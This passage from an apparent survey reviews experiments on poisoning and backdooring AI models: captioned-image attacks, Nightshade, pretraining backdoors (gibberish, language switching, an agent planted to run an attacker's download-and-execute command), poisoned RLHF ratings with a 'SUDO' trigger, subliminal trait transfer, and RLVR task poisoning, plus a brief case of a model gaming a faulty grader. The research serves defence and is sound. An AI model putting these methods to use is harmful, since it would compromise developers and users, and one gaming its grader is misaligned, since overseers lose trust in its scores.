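An attacker may not need a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned examples have labels that look correct to a person. Models such as CLIP learn from pictures and captions taken from the web, and developers do not have people check that each caption fits. During training, a CLIP-style model gives every picture and caption a position in a shared space, moving matching pairs closer together and other pairs farther apart. To classify a new picture, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the closest.

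Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked contrastive models trained on captioned images by adding pictures with false captions to the training data. To make a model misclassify one chosen photograph as a basketball, they added copies of it with various captions about basketball. If they had used only one caption, the model could have fit the false pair by changing its representation of the caption and not of the photograph.

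Three poisoned image-caption pairs among 3 million fooled 40 per cent of the models trained on the data. With 15 pairs among 15 million, the rate was 20 per cent. The backdoor attack used many different pictures with a small checkered patch added, all with captions about the attacker's chosen class. With 300 such pairs, or 0.01 per cent of the dataset, the model assigned patched pictures to that class about half the time.

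Carlini and Terzis compare this with the 1 per cent or so that earlier clean-label backdoors needed. The hundredfold difference comes partly from the type of model and partly from their attacker's ability to write false captions. Because the chosen photograph was in the training set, the attack on a single picture relies on the model memorising it. Filters for exact duplicates would remove identical copies, but an attacker can avoid this by slightly changing the picture or the wording.

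Carlini and Terzis also found early signs that the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share of the dataset. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75, it weakened once the dataset grew past a million pairs. Larger models were easier to poison. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters but worked consistently at 30 million. These models were small even then, and they could not afford to test larger ones.

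According to *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), later researchers built on this work by designing better triggers and extending it to graph data and to training spread across many computers. Carlini and colleagues also trained a poisoned image-text model in 2023 as part of their study of attacks through purchased web domains.

### Single concepts in image generators

Image generators learn from the same kind of captioned pictures. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) observed in *Nightshade* that even a huge collection has relatively few pictures of any one thing. In LAION-Aesthetic, which has 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92 per cent of the nouns they examined each appear in fewer than 0.04 per cent of the captions. An attacker who wants to corrupt what a model learns about one word therefore has to outweigh only the pictures related to that word.

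The experiments began with plain mislabelling, pairing captions about dogs with pictures of cats. About 1,000 such pairs made image generators draw the wrong thing more than 90 per cent of the time. But a standard filter that scores how well a caption fits its picture caught 89 per cent of the mislabelled pairs.

Nightshade applies the clean-label idea to get around that filter. It slightly alters a real, correctly captioned picture of a dog so that the generator's internal features for it resemble those for a cat picture. The cat pictures it imitates come from a generator prompted with "a photo of a cat", which makes them typical and similar to one another, so the poisoned examples all shift the model in the same direction. The attack succeeded 70 to 80 per cent of the time with 50 poisoned pictures and more than 84 per cent of the time with 200. With 200 pictures prepared on a different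 generator from the one under attack, it still succeeded at least 72 per cent of the time.

Poisoning one concept also affected related ones. After 100 poisoned pictures aimed at a single concept, the generator drew the most closely related concepts incorrectly 76 per cent of the time, but distant concepts only 5 per cent of the time, which is no worse than a clean model. Attacking 250 concepts with 100 poisoned pictures each damaged the whole generator, including its pictures of untargeted concepts.

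These results do not show that 50 pictures could spoil a word in a model trained on billions. In three of the four tests, Shan and colleagues took a finished generator and updated it on 100,000 new clean pictures plus the poisoned ones. The 250 attacks together added 25,000 poisoned pictures, a fifth of the enlarged set. The fourth generator was trained from scratch on a million pictures. In that test, the number of poisoned pictures needed for 90 per cent success stayed at about 2 per cent of the number of clean pictures related to the concept, even as that number grew. About 624,000 pictures in LAION-Aesthetic relate to dragons, so an attacker would need about 12,500 poisoned ones if the proportion held at that size. Carlini and Terzis instead found that the number needed was roughly constant, perhaps because no clean examples competed with their trigger patch.

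Shan and colleagues also tested countermeasures. The caption filter found only 47 per cent of Nightshade pictures, even when set to discard 10 per cent of clean data. Filtering out examples that were unusually hard for the model to fit did no better. Writing new captions automatically lowered the success rate by less than 6 percentage points, because the captioning model still captioned the pictures as dogs. But each test began with 300 poisoned pictures, so removing half of them left more than enough. Removing half would matter more if the attacker could only just get enough into the training data. Shan and colleagues did not test a detector trained on Nightshade's own output, but suggested that one might work better. A developer could produce any number of examples for it with the app they released for artists who object to unlicensed training.

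### Getting the pictures into the dataset

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. Whether a real attacker could do the same depends on how much poison the attack needs and where it has to be. Someone with a blog could post three captioned pictures, but altering half of an ImageNet class would require access to hundreds of pictures the aggregator had chosen.

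To estimate roughly how much one source could supply, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source for a class provided from 5 pictures (for "frog") to 14 (for "dog"). An attacker who controlled one such source would thus supply at most 14 per cent of a class, or 0.014 per cent of a dataset with 1,000 equal classes. That is less than a third of the share that Geiping and colleagues altered to reach an 80 per cent success rate on ImageNet.

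## Experiments on language-model pretraining

Experiments on pretraining are expensive because researchers have to train a language model from scratch each time they change the poison. Most early work therefore attacked small models or the later, cheaper stages of training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) describe *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* as the first study to poison pretraining data and check whether the effects remained in the finished chatbot.

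### Four planted behaviours

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poisoned documents made up 0.1 per cent of the text, or 100 million tokens. They then used clean post-training data to turn each model into a chatbot, first fine-tuning it on examples of helpful and safe answers, then applying direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

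The poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. An outside attacker would not know how the developer formats conversations, so the documents used the formats of five other models.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| Repeating the text of the prompt, which may include private instructions | Yes | Larger models leaked more text than clean models did under a hand-written extraction attack |
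| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent loss of safety |
| Preferring one product to another, or stating a false comparison | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

The last behaviour could affect the most people, since it needs no trigger. One model answered that Texas was slightly smaller than California. But the test was lenient, because it counted a success whenever the model gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative, even if the model would usually have written something else.

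The failure of the third attack conflicts with earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in which backdoors survived safety training. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoors into finished models, which may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that their models were too weak to learn to comply with harmful requests. When the trigger followed such a request, the 7-billion-parameter model often wrote incoherent text, so the poison had changed its behaviour without making it useful to an attacker.

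The experiments tested lower poisoning rates only for the gibberish attack. A rate of 0.01 per cent worked about as well as 0.1 per cent, and the attack still had a clear effect after post-training at 0.001 per cent, or a million tokens. Because every model trained on the same amount of text, these runs could not show whether an attacker needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of documents.

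### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues trained larger models on more text, so the same number of poisoned documents made up a smaller share of the training data. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset size. They poisoned each combination with 100, 250 or 500 documents and repeated every run from three random starting points, which gave 72 models.

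Souly and colleagues began each poisoned document with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. To test a model, they appended the trigger to 300 prompts and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. A perplexity of 100 means, roughly, that the average token had a 1 per cent chance of coming next.

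The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, or about 420,000 tokens, it succeeded at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, the poison was only 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as a 600-million-parameter model trained by the same rule, but poisoning it took no more documents. Models of different sizes also began producing gibberish after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents. This pattern was most consistent in the runs with 500 poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues did not test any number between 100 and 250, so the minimum could be anywhere in that range.

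### Switching from English to German

A second set of experiments used a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. This backdoor has to do more than break the model's output, because the German text must still make sense. Souly and colleagues inserted a trigger of three Latin words at a random point in an English text and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation.

To save computation, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from copies its developers had saved throughout pretraining and published. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, even though models in the low-rate runs had trained on far more clean text by the time they reached the same number.

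In one test, researchers took copies of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and almost at the end, and trained each on batches made up entirely of poisoned text. All three switched languages reliably after four batches. Each batch held 1,024 sequences, so this took about 4,100 poisoned sequences rather than 250.

Part of the difference may come from how the poison was arranged. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples in each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. A model updates its parameters once per batch, and they suspect that it has to make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data for the attack to work. An attacker's web pages would normally be scattered through a training set, which would favour the attacker.

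Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. After five fully poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's pretraining, the attack's success rate fell quickly at first and then more and more gradually. In another test, three mixtures of clean and poisoned data all produced success rates near 100 per cent, but the backdoors then faded at different speeds over at least 1,700 clean training steps. One faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues did not try to explain the pattern because they had tested only three mixtures.

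Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, phrases similar to the trigger sometimes set it off, but this soon became rare. Poison that arrives early in training may therefore produce a backdoor that is weaker but harder to find by accident. On seven standard benchmarks, the backdoored Pythia scored within one percentage point of the original model.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

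Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The training data combined harmless questions and answers, harmful questions with refusals, and an equal number of harmful questions with the trigger and harmful answers. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

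The same result held for GPT-3.5-turbo when it was fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the language switch, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 per cent, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. That range is 5 to 9 per cent of the smallest dataset and 0.05 to 0.09 per cent of the largest.

They fitted a formula to these runs in which the required number grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, so it hardly increases as the dataset grows. They caution that many other formulas would fit the data about as well.

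The developer's choices of learning rate and data order mattered more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters. With 1,000 examples, lowering it to a sixteenth of its highest setting raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. A contractor who supplies the examples would not normally control either choice.

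### Why the number might stay the same

Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects of scale offset each other. A larger model trains on more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example, so fewer poisoned examples are needed. They cite Bowen and colleagues (2024), who found that larger models were more susceptible to poisoning.

Their results suggest that there was little dilution to offset. Doubling the clean text made little difference for models of the same size, and so did increasing fine-tuning a hundredfold. A simpler explanation may be that clean data almost never contains the trigger, as with Carlini and Terzis's trigger patch, and so doesn't train the model to respond differently to it. Nightshade's poisoned pictures did have to compete with clean ones, and the attack needed more poisoned pictures as the number of clean ones grew. If this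 explanation is right, a fixed number of poisoned documents may be enough to plant a response to a rare phrase but not to change what a model says about a widely discussed subject.

It is also uncertain whether 250 documents would be enough for much larger models. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about 23 times as many as the largest model in the experiment. The same documents would make up about 0.000007 per cent of that text, far below any share that Souly and colleagues tested. The leading models of 2026 also have far more than 13 billion parameters.

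### Survival through post-training

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive post-training. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose gibberish attack clearly survived with a million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. Souly and colleagues used 420,000, which is between the two. The comparison is rough because the two teams wrote different kinds of poisoned documents and trained on different amounts of clean text.

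Simulated alignment training, which used German questions with English answers, largely removed the language-switch backdoor. About 2,000 of these examples reduced its success rate in Pythia to nearly zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions. In GPT-3.5-turbo, where the backdoor came from fine-tuning, 100 examples reduced the rate to below 30 per cent.

This test favoured the developer because the clean examples trained directly against the planted behaviour. Ordinary safety training similarly trains models not to comply with harmful requests, which may be why Zhang and colleagues' third attack failed. But a developer is unlikely to include examples that counteract an unusual behaviour it has not anticipated.

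### Planting an action in an agent

A poisoned agent can take harmful actions as well as produce bad text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether pretraining data could make an agent run an attacker's command. The agent writes commands in a computer's command line, and the computer runs them. The planted command downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The attacker can replace that script at any time, which changes what the memorised command does.

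Hu and colleagues trained three models, of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned. They then took each model through three clean stages of post-training: fine-tuning on examples, DPO, and reinforcement learning that rewarded it for completing command-line tasks. The earlier experiments did not include reinforcement learning of this kind, which matters because it trains the model on the kind of action the attacker wants to control.

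They compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents demonstrated the behaviour in an imitation conversation, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Others stated it as fact in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change that mentioned in passing that a certain file location now triggered the command.

The experiments also compared two triggers. One was a string of ten rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at Anthropic. The experiments used invented paths.

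These results are for the declared version after all three stages. Each figure is the percentage of test prompts on which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare characters as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Post-training did little to remove the backdoor. With the file-path trigger, the largest model scored 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning, 91.3 per cent after DPO and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. Paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data triggered the backdoor as well as those that had, so the model had learned a general pattern.

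Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the attack look stronger than it would on a single attempt. An agent that ran the command in only 8 per cent of attempts on every prompt would score about 93 per cent by this measure. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

Without the rare characters that triggered the backdoor, the poisoned agents never produced the command on ordinary command-line tasks and produced it in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts on the test tasks. Agents trained on clean data never produced it. The poison had no noticeable effect on ability. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean model.

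Declarations worked much better than demonstrations, which scored 3.2 per cent with the file path and zero with the rare characters at the largest size. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a way of responding, which later training on clean conversations overwrites, while declarations teach something more like a fact, which that training does not contradict. Declarations are also harder to filter out, because they read like ordinary documentation and have no conversation markup.

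The attack became much weaker at lower poisoning rates. Hu and colleagues tested this only on the largest model, with the rare characters and a single run at each rate. The success rate fell from 20 per cent at a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent to 0.8 per cent at 0.01 per cent, and was 1.4 per cent at 0.0005 per cent. The slight rise is probably noise. The 20 per cent came from one run, while the average over three runs was 10.5 per cent, so results varied a lot between runs.

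The lowest dose was 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues made models produce gibberish with slightly fewer tokens, though they tested the models before any post-training. An attacker appears to need far more than 250 documents to plant an action that survives post-training and usually works, at least when the trigger is a string of rare characters. Hu and colleagues did not try lower doses with the stronger file-path trigger.

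They expect the risk to grow with model size, since success rose at every step from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but current commercial models are much larger than that. Graf and colleagues (2026), who studied poison planted in web comments, found that instruction tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. The two studies planted different behaviours, and neither shows what would happen in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

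Hu and colleagues also planted only a fixed command. They did not test whether poison could teach an agent to adapt its attack to each computer, or to insert a different security flaw into each program it writes. In their summary of earlier work, they credit Souly and colleagues with showing that planted behaviour survives fine-tuning and DPO, but Souly and colleagues say they did not assess this.

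### A trigger that is not in the data

In all the backdoor experiments described so far, the trigger, or something very like it, appears in the poisoned text. A developer who learned the trigger could search for it and find the documents responsible. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) planted a response to a prompt even though neither appeared in the training data.

The experiments tested a technique meant for defense, which an attacker could also use. The owner of a dataset hides a secret in it and later checks whether someone else's model has learned it, which would show that the developer used the data.

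Bouaziz and colleagues adapt the gradient matching that Geiping and colleagues used on images. They choose a secret prompt and response made of random tokens and calculate how training on the pair would change a clean model's parameters. They then search for other text that would change the parameters in nearly the same direction.

Tokens are discrete, so the search can't adjust them in small steps as it can the pixels of an image. Bouaziz and colleagues instead give every possible token a probability at each position in the text, adjust these probabilities gradually, and then draw actual tokens from the result.

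The researchers trained models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 5 to 10 billion tokens, with less than 0.005 per cent of the text poisoned. To test whether a model had learned the secret, they gave it the secret prompt and counted how many tokens of the secret response were among its likeliest predictions. With 20 predictions allowed and a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a randomly chosen token had about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being among them. The chance that an unpoisoned model would match four secret responses at least as well as the largest poisoned model did was less than 1 in 10^55.

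This is overwhelming evidence that the model had trained on the dataset, but it does not show that an attacker could control the model's output. A token counts as a match even if the model ranks it twentieth, and nobody would type a prompt of 256 random tokens by accident.

The poison was also easy to remove. It looked like scrambled text, and an ordinary quality classifier rated every poisoned sample as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues inserted repeated copies of each sample, which deduplication would reduce. They assumed that the dataset's owner knows how the developer's model divides text into tokens, and they left for future work whether the backdoor survives post-training. Still, the experiment shows that a developer cannot rule out a backdoor by searching the training data for the trigger.

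### Medical falsehoods

An attacker who wants to spread a false claim needs no trigger, but the attack's effect depends on what else the training data contains on the subject. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this kind of attack with medical misinformation in the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. According to a US government agency's summary of their *Nature Medicine* paper (AHRQ PSNet, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025), even a small amount of misinformation could produce a model that endangers patients.

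Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* describes an experiment in which researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with false statements about vaccines. These tokens made up 0.001 per cent of the text and were spread over 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each. The poisoned model produced 4.8 per cent more harmful content than a clean one. A language model wrote the articles. The researchers generated 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours, so an attacker would have little trouble producing the text.

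Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack also had a clear effect with a million poisoned tokens, but the two experiments measured very different things, so comparing them cannot show whether clean text about vaccines weakened the poison. Even a small increase could matter, because it would affect people who ask ordinary questions about vaccines and have no reason to suspect the answers.

NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the research, reports that the most popular open benchmarks for medical language models failed to detect the poisoned ones. A likely reason is that these benchmarks cover many subjects, so a model can score well overall while repeating falsehoods about one of them. A test with enough questions about vaccines might have exposed the poisoning, whereas backdoored models pass benchmarks because the questions don't contain the trigger.

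Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers instead of its training data. Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025) describes a system that compares the answers with biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. Nobody has to find the poisoned articles, and the system could also catch honest mistakes. However, it can check only claims that the graph covers, and a hospital that uses it has to trust whoever compiled the graph.

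## Experiments on fine-tuning and feedback data supplied by others

Most people whose text ends up in pretraining did not write it for a model. Post-training data comes largely from suppliers who know what the developer will use it for. The suppliers differ in how much they let the developer see:

| Supplier | What the developer receives | What the developer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors and their annotators | Example answers, or ratings of a model's answers | Every item, but who produced it only if the contractor says so |
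| Crowdworkers on a labelling platform | The same | Every item and each account's past work, but little about the person behind the account |
| Users of a chatbot | Prompts and ratings | The conversations and account histories, though there are too many to read |
| Public instruction datasets | Tasks with answers, from many contributors | Every example, but its author only if the maintainers kept a record |
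| Another model | Generated answers | Every answer, but not the instructions the model was following unless the seller discloses them |
| Vendors of training environments and graders | Software in which a model practises tasks, and a program or model that scores it | The code if the vendor delivers it, or only the scores if the grader runs on the vendor's computers |

The last column is inferred from what each supplier hands over, and a contract may give the developer more or less access. One training set can also combine data from several suppliers. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, note that FLAN-PaLM combined more than 1,000 public datasets and that InstructGPT was trained partly on prompts users submitted on OpenAI's website.

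All the experiments on suppliers of fine-tuning and feedback data start with a supplier who is already corrupt. Researchers have hardly measured how often attackers get into a contractor's workforce, so the attack success rates from these experiments are not estimates of risk.

### Instructions that anyone can submit

Instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks written as instructions so that it can follow instructions for tasks it has not seen. Wan and colleagues tested whether the effects of poisoned training data could also carry over to unseen tasks.

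They trained models on ten datasets, with about 500 examples from each. Half were about whether a text is positive or negative, and half were about whether a comment is toxic. They poisoned five of the datasets to make the models judge any text favourably if it mentioned James Bond. They then tested the models on hostile texts containing the name, taken from 13 datasets the models had never seen.

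A model with 3 billion parameters misjudged 92.8 per cent of these texts when its training set included 100 wrongly labelled examples, roughly 2 per cent of the set. The rate was 55.6 per cent with 100 correctly labelled examples and 77.6 per cent with 400.

The correctly labelled examples were favourable texts that mentioned the name often but that another model classified as negative. One was "I found the characters a bit bland, but James Bond saved it as always." Most of the wording suggests a bad review, so the model being trained learns to associate the favourable label with the name.

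Larger models were easier to poison in this test. A second attack, which tried to make models fail at any task involving the name, was less effective on larger models. It lowered the average score by 36.9 points on the smallest model and 25 points on the largest, which had 11 billion parameters.

Wan and colleagues also tried discarding the examples that the model found hardest to fit. Removing 6.3 per cent of the data eliminated half the poisoned examples and cut the misjudged share to 35.2 per cent, but ordinary accuracy fell by 3 per cent. Unlike most current chatbots, none of their models were further trained on human preferences.

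### Ratings from a corrupt annotator

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts it so that

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

matches the recorded choices, where σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. The chatbot then practises writing answers that the reward model scores highly.

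In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined an annotator who writes prompts asking for something harmful, ends each with the word "SUDO", and always chooses the more harmful answer. They simulated this by adding the word to some prompts in a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons and reversing the choices for those prompts.

Reversing 212 comparisons, or 0.5 per cent, was enough to corrupt the reward model. On prompts with the trigger, it preferred the safer answer in 42.5 per cent of pairs, down from 73 per cent. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall. But the chatbot began to give harmful answers to triggered prompts only when about 5 per cent of the comparisons, or more than 2,100, were poisoned.

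The reward model needs less poison than the chatbot because it trains directly on the attacker's choices. The chatbot trains on its own answers, so the attacker can influence this stage only through the corrupted reward model and the prompts, which the developer reuses. A chatbot that usually refuses has to produce a harmful answer by chance before a high score can reinforce it. More poison gives the chatbot more triggered prompts to train on and widens the margin by which the reward model prefers harmful answers. The 42.5 per cent figure does not reflect that margin, since it counts only which answer scored higher.

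Rando and Tramèr also suspect that the method tolerates false ratings because honest annotators often disagree. A poisoning rate of 3 per cent was enough when the chatbot trained on every prompt twice, or when the attacker targeted only one topic, murder.

They think 5 per cent may be impractical for an attacker, because one in 20 annotators would have to be corrupt if all shared the work equally. The experiment assumed that nobody checked the ratings and that the same person wrote the prompt and chose the answer, as in Anthropic's dataset. Having someone else choose the answer would make the attack harder. Searching the data for harmful text would not help detect the attack, because developers deliberately collect harmful prompts to teach the model to refuse them.

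### Poison in two stages

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, examined how data poisoning attacks interact. They first trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 instruction examples, of which 4,500 paired a harmful request with a refusal. They poisoned some of these 4,500 by adding a trigger phrase to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 90 of them (2 per cent) made the models comply with more than 90 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Later preference training on clean data reduced this rate to almost zero.

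Poisoning 5 per cent of the comparisons used for the reward model had almost no effect on its own either. Poisoning the instructions as well made the larger models comply with triggered requests, but not the smallest model.

The failure of poisoned comparisons alone conflicts with Rando and Tramèr's result. One possible reason is that Rando and Tramèr also used the poisoned data in the earlier fine-tuning stage in their main experiments, though they say the attack works without this. Another is that Sanderson and colleagues' models had already been trained on thousands of refusals, and so seldom wrote a harmful answer for the corrupted reward model to reinforce.

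DPO gives the developer less protection because it trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, reversing 1.5 per cent of the comparisons, without any other poison, produced a 92.8 per cent success rate, and reversing 2 per cent raised it to 100 per cent. Reversing 1 per cent of the comparisons and poisoning 0.5 per cent of the refusals, about 22 examples, also produced a 100 per cent success rate.

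These combined attacks used the same trigger in both stages. When Sanderson and colleagues simulated two independent attackers with different triggers, the later attack dominated. The greater danger is therefore one attacker who tampers with data from two suppliers, or one supplier who provides both kinds of data. A developer who tested each dataset separately could wrongly conclude that both were harmless.

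### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers can avoid human annotators by buying answers from another model. But in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's traits when trained on that model's output, even if the output is unrelated to those traits. They called this effect subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the method in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every continuation that contains anything but numbers and separators, so a filter for mentions of cats would have nothing to remove. They then train a second model, the student, on the remaining continuations without showing it the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often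 than before training.

In this form, the effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that it almost disappeared when a Qwen model trained on data from GPT-4o. This comparison also serves as a control, because if the numbers contained a message in some ordinary code, a capable model from another family might have learned it too.

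A more likely explanation is that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal computation in a certain direction, and that a student with the same starting parameters can most easily imitate the numbers by shifting the same way. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence for this and adds that most of the effect comes from the few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Backdoors can pass between models in the same way.

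Nief and colleagues found that the effect appeared when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small addition to the model, but vanished when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student model named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9 per cent when it was empty. Before fine-tuning, the model named them in 8.9 per cent. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI does not publish its method, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same limits apply there.

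### Whether filtering or paraphrasing stops it

Draganov and colleagues used ordinary questions and answers instead of numbers, and the trait passed between model families. Their teacher model, Google's Gemma 3, gave brief answers to up to 52,000 everyday prompts while following a hidden instruction to favour a target such as the United Kingdom. They removed answers that matched any of about 100 patterns, such as "British" and "Parliament", and answers in which another model detected any favourable sentiment.

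They then trained GPT-4.1 on the remaining answers and asked it to name its favourite in 50 differently worded questions. It chose the United Kingdom 50 per cent of the time when they had discarded a random tenth of the data for comparison. It did so 56 per cent of the time after they used a filter that was given the target and the method of attack, and 44 per cent of the time after another model had paraphrased every answer. Paraphrasing sometimes had a larger effect. It cut the rate from 78 to 24 per cent when the target was Ronald Reagan and the student was the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. None of the 11 defences they applied to the data worked consistently.

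The text may have contained some clues. One answer that the informed filter removed listed "bin liners", a British term, among things people forget to buy for a party. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate such subtle wording with a target during pretraining, which would explain why the trait can pass between model families. They did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

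The main experiments also used datasets in which every answer was poisoned. In smaller tests, 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The share of poisoned answers therefore mattered more than the number, unlike in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. The clean answers may have weakened the effect of the poisoned ones, as clean pictures did in the Nightshade experiments. A seller who supplies the whole dataset controls this share, which one contributor among many cannot do.

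Paraphrasing can also introduce unwanted preferences into training data. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a planted preference paraphrased existing text, and the student model trained on it picked up the preference despite strict checks that the meaning had not changed. The tests used a single small model, and the effect was strong for two of five traits, weak for two and absent for one.

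A buyer therefore cannot establish that synthetic data is safe just by reading it. Knowing which model generated the data helps. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), traits pass most consistently between models with a common origin, though they can pass between others when the prompts cover many subjects. The buyer may not be able to tell from the text which model wrote it, and so has to rely on the seller's records.

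*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing methods of preventing subliminal learning require the developer to know the trait in advance. It also describes an alternative for a developer with several datasets for the same task, which is to combine what models learn from them so that a trait present in only a minority of the datasets does not show in the output. A buyer could get such datasets from different sellers, but this would not help if all the sellers had used the same compromised teacher.

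The buyer can also check the trained model by asking it direct questions. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, this method raised suspicion about the ordinary poisoned models every time, but also about a clean model 30 per cent of the time. It worked much less well when the preference appeared only with a trigger.

### Training environments and graders

Reinforcement learning can also use tasks with answers that a program checks, such as mathematics problems. Sanderson and colleagues consider this method essentially immune to poisoned preference ratings because it doesn't use any. But the tasks may come from outside. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added about 200 poisoned tasks to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000, which made models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They didn't change the checker, so a developer who inspected only the checker would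 not have found the attack.

When no program can check an answer, developers often use another language model as a judge. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave judges a preference for an animal and had them score lists of invented words or numbers. The student model wrote the lists and received only the scores. In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preference moved detectably towards the judge's animal, compared with a student whose judge preferred a different animal.

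The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent. In some of the 17 settings, the animal that the student named did not measurably change. The students had fewer than 2 billion parameters. Kim and Choi also report that judges favouring rude, harsh or persuasive answers could pass on those tendencies. They detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family, so a vendor's judge may be riskier if it shares a base model with the customer's chatbot.

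Neither study altered the software of a training environment, as a corrupt vendor could. Graders also have accidental faults. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a set of test environments for agents, reports that a model trained with its grader learned to get high scores without doing the task properly. The developers discovered the fault only because the model exploited it.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) proposes searching for such faults before training. It separates the grader from the files the agent can change, then has one model look for ways to earn rewards without completing the task while another repairs the grader. This could also expose such faults when they are deliberate, but it may miss poisoned tasks like those of Guo and colleagues, because the grader in those tasks works as intended.

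## Measurements of how outsiders can reach public datasets

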